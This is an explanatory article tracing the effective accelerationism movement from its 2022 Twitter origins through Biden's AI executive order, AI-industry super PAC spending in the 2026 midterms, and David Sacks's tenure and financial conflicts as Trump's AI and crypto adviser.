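# Effective accelerationism's path into US politics after 2024

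## Effective accelerationism and US AI policy before the 2024 election

Effective accelerationism (usually written "e/acc" and pronounced ee-ack) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers believe that faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), is a moral good and that governments should not slow it down. After the 2024 US presidential election, investors with similar views advised President Donald Trump, and the federal government turned against much of the AI regulation that President Joe Biden had begun. People disagree about whether the movement caused this change or Trump's government would have made it anyway, for instance to compete with China. Judging this requires knowing what e/acc's founders wanted before the election and what the US government was then doing about AI.

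### The origins of e/acc

The name "effective accelerationism" began as a joke among people who met in late-night voice chats on Twitter, sometimes with only five or ten listeners. Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet culture, traces it to posts of May 31 and June 1, 2022, in which a few pseudonymous users took credit for inventing a new philosophy "with the boys". They included bayeslord and Beff Jezos, who was the best known. They chose the name to mock effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members had long championed AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI.

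In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Baker-White, 2023, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*). Verdon had since co-founded Extropic, a startup developing AI chips, with about $14 million in early funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

In July 2022 Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the movement's principles, though not its first post. It argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that markets are how a civilisation learns to do so. Verdon's political argument, which does not depend on the physics, is that many competing experiments will find good uses for a new technology sooner than any central authority can. He argues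 that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to steer, and that heavy regulation suppresses the variety (he says "variance") on which progress depends. He has conceded that more variance means more potential for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

E/acc's followers call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. In 2023 many of those opponents worked in the AI industry. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction from AI. Verdon distrusted such warnings when they came from companies. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*),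 he suggested that the leading firms' proposals could serve regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

Several prominent technologists supported effective accelerationism. In *Tech Strikes Back*, an early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova listed the investor Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official, among those interested in the movement. Some of these supporters added "e/acc" to their online names. Asparouhova also observed that the movement had no concrete agenda.

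### What the founders' views imply for policy

E/acc had no policy programme, so its policy has to be pieced together from the *Notes* and the founders' public statements. The most useful record is diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a long conversation in about March 2023 between Verdon, bayeslord, Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit. Four positions are fairly clear from the transcript.

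Effective accelerationists opposed proposals to license the training of AI models, or the possession of large amounts of data or computing power. Bayeslord called such proposals a "massive risk" to acceleration. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator who controlled chips would control everything built on them. Verdon feared a future in which Nvidia, the main supplier, sold only to approved organisations. Bayeslord joked about an agency for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic at the core of these models, that would hold algorithms in billion-dollar trials like those for new drugs.

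They also wanted developers to release models openly. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had just leaked, and Masad was delighted. Bayeslord defended openness with what sounds much like a safety argument, saying that someone who builds a powerful system for bad ends has more to gain when only a few companies have powerful systems and everyone else has weak ones. Bayeslord thought society would adapt to new capabilities as they arrived if they spread evenly. This argument holds only if defenders adapt about as fast as attackers, and bayeslord offered no evidence that they would.

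Both founders of e/acc, Verdon and bayeslord, repeatedly said that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord preferred to call reliability engineering. They objected to basing policy on fear, and to the power a few people might gain as a result. Verdon spoke of "hall monitors" who wanted the keys to the economy. These objections apply less clearly to a government laboratory that tests models without approving or forbidding them than to a licensing agency.

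The fourth position is distrust of government power over AI, whoever is in office. Bayeslord said his alarm grew out of a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which bayeslord loosely paraphrased as recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government to keep civilisation stable. According to Reason, Verdon wanted no single corporation or government to control artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability). He also praised the US response to Covid-19 because each state could try its own policy and learn from the others. The same reasoning seems to favour letting states try different AI laws, though Verdon did not draw that conclusion.

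China played a small part in these arguments, and neither founder said that the United States should move faster because China was doing so. The *Notes* mention China only in passing, as a model of surveillance. In the 2023 conversation, Verdon worried that China's hold on metals and a possible invasion of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of chips, were weak points in the hardware supply chain. He then complained that effective altruists were looking for weak points in the same supply chain in order to regulate it.

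### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen brought these themes to a much larger audience. He had co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm often called a16z. In June 2023, he published a 7,000-word essay attacking "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). On October 16, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which declared a belief in "accelerationism", defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He wrote that any slowing of AI would result in deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

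A section headed "The Enemy" lists bad ideas, which Andreessen took care to distinguish from bad people. "Existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" appear there, as do central planning and regulatory capture. In place of footnotes he gave a list of "patron saints" whose work readers should look up, and the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord stand at the top of it. (The list is alphabetical, and the @ sign sorts first.)

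In a passage with no counterpart in the *Notes*, Andreessen wrote that America and its allies should be strong, that military and economic strength come from technology, and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Officials in Washington could accept this argument without reading the rest of the text or being interested in thermodynamics.

In his manifesto, Andreessen called his outlook a material philosophy rather than a political one, and said its adherents included people on the left and the right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has the stronger argument, because Andreessen could not name statism and the precautionary principle as enemies and stay neutral about government. Still, Andreessen did not ask for any particular law to be passed or repealed.

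### Who belongs to e/acc

In what follows, "e/acc" covers only people who took the label or adopted the movement's texts. "Accelerationist" covers anyone who wants AI built quickly with little regulation, whatever their reasons. (Philosophers had used the second word before, for theories about capitalism associated with the British writer Nick Land. That older sense plays no part here.)

Verdon helped found e/acc and write its principles. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, is an accelerationist but not part of e/acc. In *Keep open source free* (2023), a letter to his readers, Ng urged governments not to pass rules that stifle open-source development, and sided with France and Germany against European provisions that would burden companies building large general-purpose models. Both are also e/acc positions, but Ng supported them with ordinary arguments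 about software.

Andreessen's connection to e/acc is less clear. In the 2023 conversation he was unsure whether he was "a full effective accelerationist" and settled on "un-ironic accelerationist". He then said the problem with the past fifty years had been too little growth and new technology, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon replied. By October Andreessen was recommending e/acc's founders to his readers, which is enough to count him as part of the movement. But worry about stagnation was common among technologists long before 2022; the economist Tyler Cowen had published a widely read book on it in 2011. E/acc gave Andreessen a name and some allies for a view he could have held without it, so the fact that a policy pleased him is, on its own, weak evidence that e/acc produced it.

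### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, two weeks after the manifesto, Biden signed the executive order that accelerationists of every kind came to see as their main target for repeal. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with eight principles, including the safety of AI systems, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy, and then assigns tasks with deadlines. Most of the tasks were for the government itself, and only a few applied to private companies.

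| Duty | Who had to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the training, security and test results of very large models | Companies developing them or planning to | Binding, under the Defense Production Act |
| Report the location and power of very large computing clusters | Any company, person or organisation with one | Binding, under the same act |
| Report foreign customers who train large models | US cloud computing providers | Binding only once the Commerce Department completed a rule |
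| Write guidelines for safe development and testing | The National Institute of Standards and Technology | Binding on the institute; a basis for industry standards, not a mandate for companies |
| Assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure every year | Agencies that regulate it | Binding on those agencies; independent regulators merely encouraged |
| Follow the principles on civil rights, bias and consumer protection | Federal agencies, apart from independent regulators | Binding as far as existing law allowed |

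The reporting duty on developers was the strictest of these. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to put it into effect within 90 days. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The examples were helping non-experts to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which people in AI safety had worried about for years.

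Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce chose a better measure. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A computing cluster also had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections and could in theory perform a combined 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

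A developer above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the model weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The reporting section gave the government no power to refuse a licence or block a release, so a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

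The rules for cloud providers rested on a different power, the president's authority over national emergencies. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that the rules were a response to malicious foreign activity online. That part of the order was already more about foreign rivals than about safety in e/acc's sense.

Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lacked equal opportunity. He told agencies to enforce existing consumer protection law and to guard against unintended bias. These instructions reached companies mainly through agencies and laws that already applied to them. The AGORA database entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to government.

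### The first objections

Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, questioned Biden's use of a defence production law in the order to oversee commercial software. Investors complained that the order favoured big companies. Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of concern, which Masad and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral also signed. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Press Herald that OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most people in the industry, and that the order had shown engineers that regulation might come sooner than they expected. Early in 2024, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024).

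That charge doesn't fit the order's reporting duty well, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations spared almost every startup and covered only the richest laboratories. It fits better for open models, since a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot protect them afterwards. Judged against e/acc's four positions, the order was milder than the reaction to it suggested. It did not impose licensing, and its reporting rules did not forbid open release. But it did give the government information about private training runs and set agencies to work on testing, and the founders had reason to see both as first steps toward stricter rules.

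The dispute did not yet follow party lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had attacked the draft order as a set of barriers to innovation, and Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that December against the spirit of "effective acceleration". But e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right in a Twitter poll, The New Atlantis reported. In a post quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as "nonpartisan". Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

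## Campaign money from the 2024 election to the 2026 midterms

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they were backing Trump for president, and explained why on their firm's podcast. The firm had just set out its "Little Tech" agenda, a set of policies to help startups compete with big established companies, and the two men said they would support any candidate who shared it. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, one of those big companies. Most of their complaints about Biden had little to do with AI.

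One complaint was about cryptocurrency. The two men, who described themselves as the largest crypto investors in the world, were annoyed that Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting while running what they saw as a campaign against the industry. They also disliked Biden's antitrust policy and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would have taxed very rich people on the rise in value of assets they had not yet sold. Andreessen treated the tax as the last straw. Founders and venture investors hold much of their wealth in such assets, and the tax would have affected investors in AI startups no more than investors in other startups.

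On AI, Andreessen objected to the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. Fortune (2024) quoted his worry that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves" with regulation while China pressed ahead. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a Chinese victory would be worse. Horowitz thought this was closer to the truth than the White House's elaborate theories, and said regulation should wait until something happened that needed it. These arguments are closer to the passage on national strength in Andreessen's manifesto than to anything in Verdon's *Notes*.

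Mike Masnick, who quotes the podcast at length in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), thinks policy was never the real reason. He points to how long the two men spent complaining that Biden would not see them, and how much they enjoyed their dinner with Trump and their friendship with his family. He has a point, but by their own account they had made their case to Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so the policy quarrel was probably real as well.

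Both men planned to donate to Trump's side, and other technology investors already had. In June 2024, according to TIME, Trump said on a podcast that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's White House adviser in charge of AI (informally, the "AI czar"), had hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco that month. Elon Musk later gave far more than any of them.

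### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Republicans released their party platform on July 8, 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*, 2024), about a week before the podcast came out. They promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In place of the order, they offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Andreessen and Horowitz read this passage aloud on the podcast, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan. They said they had discussed the subject with Trump ten days earlier, over a three-hour dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey.

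Masnick concludes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, which the dates barely allow. If the two men recorded the episode shortly before its release on July 16, the dinner took place a day or two before the platform appeared. But Andreessen said only that they had "confirmed" Trump's position, which Trump had already held for seven months. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, he promised to cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one".

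Trump is the best-documented influence on the wording. Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024), two former technology advisers in Biden's White House, wrote that he had reportedly drafted and edited parts of the platform. The language about free speech and left-wing ideas fits what he had said in Iowa, while the line about innovation is closer to what the industry was saying. TechNet, a trade group, had attacked the order from the start, as had several think tanks, and NetChoice, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the promise of repeal. In December 2023, Horowitz had attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and said his firm would support like-minded candidates and oppose the others. According to ITPro Today, staff at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, were helping to draft an AI order for a second Trump term. No clear public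 evidence shows that any of these people or groups supplied the sentence.

Republicans also had a partisan reason to want the order gone. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, called the promise an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI policy by decree. The investors' endorsement cannot have caused the promise, because Trump had made it the previous year. At most, their support made him more likely to win and gave him a reason to keep his word.

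### Fairshake's method

By then, Andreessen Horowitz was also a major donor to Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used to influence Congress. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake's method was to build an enormous fund, use it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and give money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

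Fairshake's spending against its opponents was also meant to influence politicians it had not targeted. In 2024 it spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and a critic of the crypto industry. When Brown lost his seat, Fairshake announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was a good way to end a political career. Brown's defeat could influence other senators if they believed Armstrong, even if Brown would have lost anyway.

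Fairshake advertised a 91 per cent success rate for 2024, but much of that came from careful selection of candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which crypto groups spread fairly small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway. The strategy rewards loyalty and makes the group look unbeatable. The advocacy group Stand With Crypto chose its endorsements in much the same way in 2024, when 27 of 39 candidates it endorsed had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

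### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network for the AI industry similar to crypto's Fairshake. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network wanted light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws.

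The resemblance to Fairshake was deliberate. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking technology money in elections, found that the two networks shared a strategist. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, called Think Big, one for Republicans, called American Mission, and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some months later, the filings of its three super PACs showed only about $76 million. The rest may be pledges, or money held by the non-profit.

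Fortune (2025) reported that the founders said at the launch that they would oppose policies that stifled innovation or helped China gain "global AI superiority". Their position mostly matched that of Sacks, who was then the AI czar. Andreessen was an e/acc supporter, but there's no sign that e/acc supplied the network's message. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement that American Mission ran before the March primary for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. The advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". It did not mention AI, so it is unlikely to have changed voters' views on the subject. American Mission spent about $372,000 on it. Gober won the nomination, which may have gained the network an ally in Congress.

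By the middle of 2026 the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. In October 2025 the White House was reportedly displeased that the industry was funding a group that helped Democrats at all. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

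### The Innovation Council

A more partisan alternative, Innovation Council Action, appeared at the end of March 2026. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, announced the group's $100 million campaign to promote the president's AI agenda in the midterms (Bloomberg Government, *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda*, 2026). Sacks welcomed the group and said it would play "a critical role" in advancing that agenda.

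Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records and of Meta's and Google's advertising archives had found no spending by the council. An officer of the council had filed papers to dissolve it in April and withdrawn them eleven minutes later. The next day he filed to close a related political committee. A video the council had put on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesman replied that the council's plans had never depended on that committee, and that reports of its spending were accurate. As a non-profit, the council could keep its donors secret, but it would have had to report any advertising for or against federal candidates. In Stan's account of the November results, the AI money came from two other networks, Leading the Future and its main opponent.

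### Groups in favour of regulation

That opponent was Public First, which started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, and a former Republican congressman from Utah leads the other. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026. According to the American public radio station WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast sums went to opponents of regulation. Anthropic has stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit may not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First.

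Fairshake had faced no comparable opposition in 2024, when hardly anyone was willing to spend millions of dollars to support stricter crypto rules. Supporters of AI regulation, however, had a rich company and its employees behind them. Spending by the two sides has been fairly even. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026, groups it called "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put contributions from AI companies and a handful of individuals, including money not yet spent, at over $180 million.

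The two sides also chose their races differently, at least early on. Irwin observed in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was claiming near-certain winners as its own, while Public First spent money where it might change the result.

### Alex Bores and the argument that the money backfires

Leading the Future made one serious attempt to punish a candidate in the way that had made Fairshake feared. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, when he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, roughly all it had spent against candidates by then. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

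Before the vote, Anton Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that attacking Bores was a mistake. Leicht writes about AI policy and would like the accelerationists to do better. He thinks Fairshake's method depends on frightening politicians, which requires defeats with only one plausible explanation. In his view, Bores was a bad target because he was likeable and his proposals were moderate enough for many people in the industry. The attacks also brought him publicity and donations, and drew in the other side's money. Even if Bores lost, people would keep arguing about why, and a politician considering an AI bill would have little reason to be afraid. Moderates might even decide that fighting the accelerationists was an easy way to get attention. Leicht also expected the opposing money to grow once OpenAI and Anthropic had gone public and made their safety-minded employees rich.

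Leicht's larger objection was that accelerationists had asked Congress to block state AI laws while offering almost nothing in their place. He conceded that this had "worked", in the sense that Congress had neither blocked the states nor regulated AI itself. But he argued that someone would regulate eventually, after an accident or a bad poll, and that politicians would then use whatever proposals already existed, none of them written by accelerationists. By the 2028 presidential primaries, moderates friendly to technology would have no record to defend against populists of either party. Leicht would rather the money support those moderates and a fairly broad federal law that includes help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies.

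Bores lost in June, finishing second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was still going to send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress despite the network's $8 million in spending. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and took this to mean that it knew it had not decided the race. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), though as the losing candidate he had an interest in saying so. Axios also described Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia made AI money an issue in his state Senate campaign and won.

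Leicht had predicted this sort of muddle and warned that safety advocates would exaggerate how badly the spending was going. The spending may still have frightened some legislators. A state legislator in Ohio or Georgia may know nothing about Lasher and remember only that a man who wrote an AI law faced an $8 million campaign and lost. Measuring that effect would require counting the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

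Leading the Future's leaders answered doubts about their strategy by pointing to their record. Zac Moffatt, Vlasto's co-leader, told Fox News in April that the network's recent wins had let it expand into more races. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. The record is less impressive because the races were not close. Every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had also won. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune in June that it was too early to call any of these strategies a complete success or failure.

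### The November 2026 results

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular data centres and fears about jobs had made AI. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in hand across its network. It spent about $10 million on the general election in total, most of it in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

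Gil (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3. The table lists some competitive races in which AI groups spent money at some stage, using figures from White and Stan.

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
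| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
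| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

Every Republican in the table lost, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had helped or attacked them. These included Marques, whom Public First backed, and Graham, whom Leading the Future backed. Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that year, so their party is a simpler explanation than their donors. The pattern extended beyond AI. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, described billionaires of several kinds losing that night, including Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who had run for office themselves.

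There is better evidence that voters disliked AI than that they disliked AI money. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thought that anger about data centres had helped Democrats in important races. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". People who object to a data centre near their homes may have no opinion about testing AI models, but, much as Leicht had feared, a candidate could now expect to gain from attacking an opponent for being close to the AI industry.

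The crypto industry, whose methods the AI groups had copied, also did badly. It spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Brown's defeat in 2024 had made some senators fear Fairshake, and his victory gave them reason to reconsider. A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing causes.

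Leading the Future spent too little in close general elections for the November results to reveal much about what such spending can do. The low spending did show that the network's leaders did not trust their deterrent enough to use it when control of Congress was at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The investors also kept influence that did not depend on the 2026 election results. Sacks had left his White House job that spring, but Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that he still had direct access to the president in September.

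## The technology investors who became White House advisers

A month after the 2024 election, Trump chose a venture capitalist to run AI policy. Others from technology investment later took White House jobs or joined a council that advises the president. Almost none of them had legal authority over AI companies. They could draft documents and persuade Trump, but other officials had to issue the rules.

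### David Sacks

David Sacks was an early executive at PayPal, founded the office software company Yammer and later co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. On December 5, 2024, Trump named him to the new post of AI and crypto czar. Trump also picked Sacks to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as McKenzie reported in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’* (2024).

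Trump's team created the czar's post for Sacks and then scaled it back, according to press reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks did not want to give up Craft Ventures or work for the government full-time. He became a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may keep outside jobs and pay. The law limits their government work to 130 days in any 365. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

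A working year has about 250 days, so a half-time job just fits the 130-day limit, provided that Sacks did no government business while he was in California. Warren and seven other members of Congress doubted this. In a September 2025 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), they calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House counted only the days he worked as czar. The lawmakers pointed out that any day with more than trivial work counts under federal ethics guidance, and asked whether he had been answering official emails from the West Coast.

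Sacks stepped down on March 26, 2026, fourteen months after he started. He said he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*.

David Sacks had no power to make binding rules. He influenced policy by chairing a presidential working group on cryptocurrency, helping to write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and arguing with Trump in person. He also helped shape the December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it.

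### One adviser for AI and cryptocurrency

The job probably combined AI and cryptocurrency because the same investors cared about both. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about Biden's treatment of crypto at least as bitterly as about his AI order, and Sacks owned a good deal of crypto himself. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump explained the double job by calling AI and cryptocurrency "two areas critical to the future of American competitiveness", but the two technologies have little else in common.

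Sacks's work on crypto produced results quickly. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an order that set up the working group under Sacks, revoked Biden's 2022 order on digital assets and barred federal agencies from developing a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve. That July, the group published its recommendations for regulating the industry, and Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar, or something nearly as safe, for every dollar's worth of coins. ForkLog, a crypto news site, credits Sacks with a part in both the recommendations and the law. When he left, he was still promoting the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on regulating crypto markets.

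The GENIUS Act was a more durable success than anything Sacks achieved on AI, because only Congress can repeal it, while the next president can revoke Trump's AI orders. Crypto companies also wanted rules that would make their product respectable, which Congress finds fairly easy to provide, whereas the AI investors mostly wanted Congress to stop the states from making rules. Half of Sacks's work had nothing to do with e/acc's founders, who had no programme for stablecoins.

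### The dispute over Sacks's investments

After his appointment, Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. The holdings included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, according to Fortune (2025), and Sacks had also owned shares in Coinbase. He kept some stakes in private crypto companies, which are harder to sell.

Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived this rule for Sacks on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to the text published by The Lever. The waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole crypto industry, but did not cover decisions about a single company he partly owned. Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments.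 But he judged that the private crypto stakes, which made up less than 3.8 per cent of Sacks's investment assets, were too small to affect Sacks's integrity.

Warren replied that a percentage meant little because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential, so nobody outside the government could see the total. She also noted that on the evening she wrote, he was reportedly co-hosting a dinner, at $1.5 million a head, to raise money from the crypto industry for a super PAC supporting Trump.

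The argument over David Sacks's financial conflicts turned to AI on November 30, 2025, when the New York Times published its investigation "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". The Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's filings, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers", which she likened to a pardon in advance.

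Sacks's lawyer called the article a "hit piece" that wilfully misunderstood his role, TheWrap reported in *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Sacks said on his podcast that the job had cost him a lot of money and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, which included stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. However, Warrington wrote in the crypto waiver that the White House had consulted the office but made the final decision itself, and Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

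The figure of 449 is also a poor measure of what Sacks stood to gain, because by 2025 almost any software company could claim some tie to AI, and many of these stakes may be small. Still, someone with hundreds of small stakes across an industry benefits from light regulation of it, which is what Sacks recommended. He had a financial reason to want it whether or not he had read any e/acc writing. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was bad judgement about the risks, rather than his investments.

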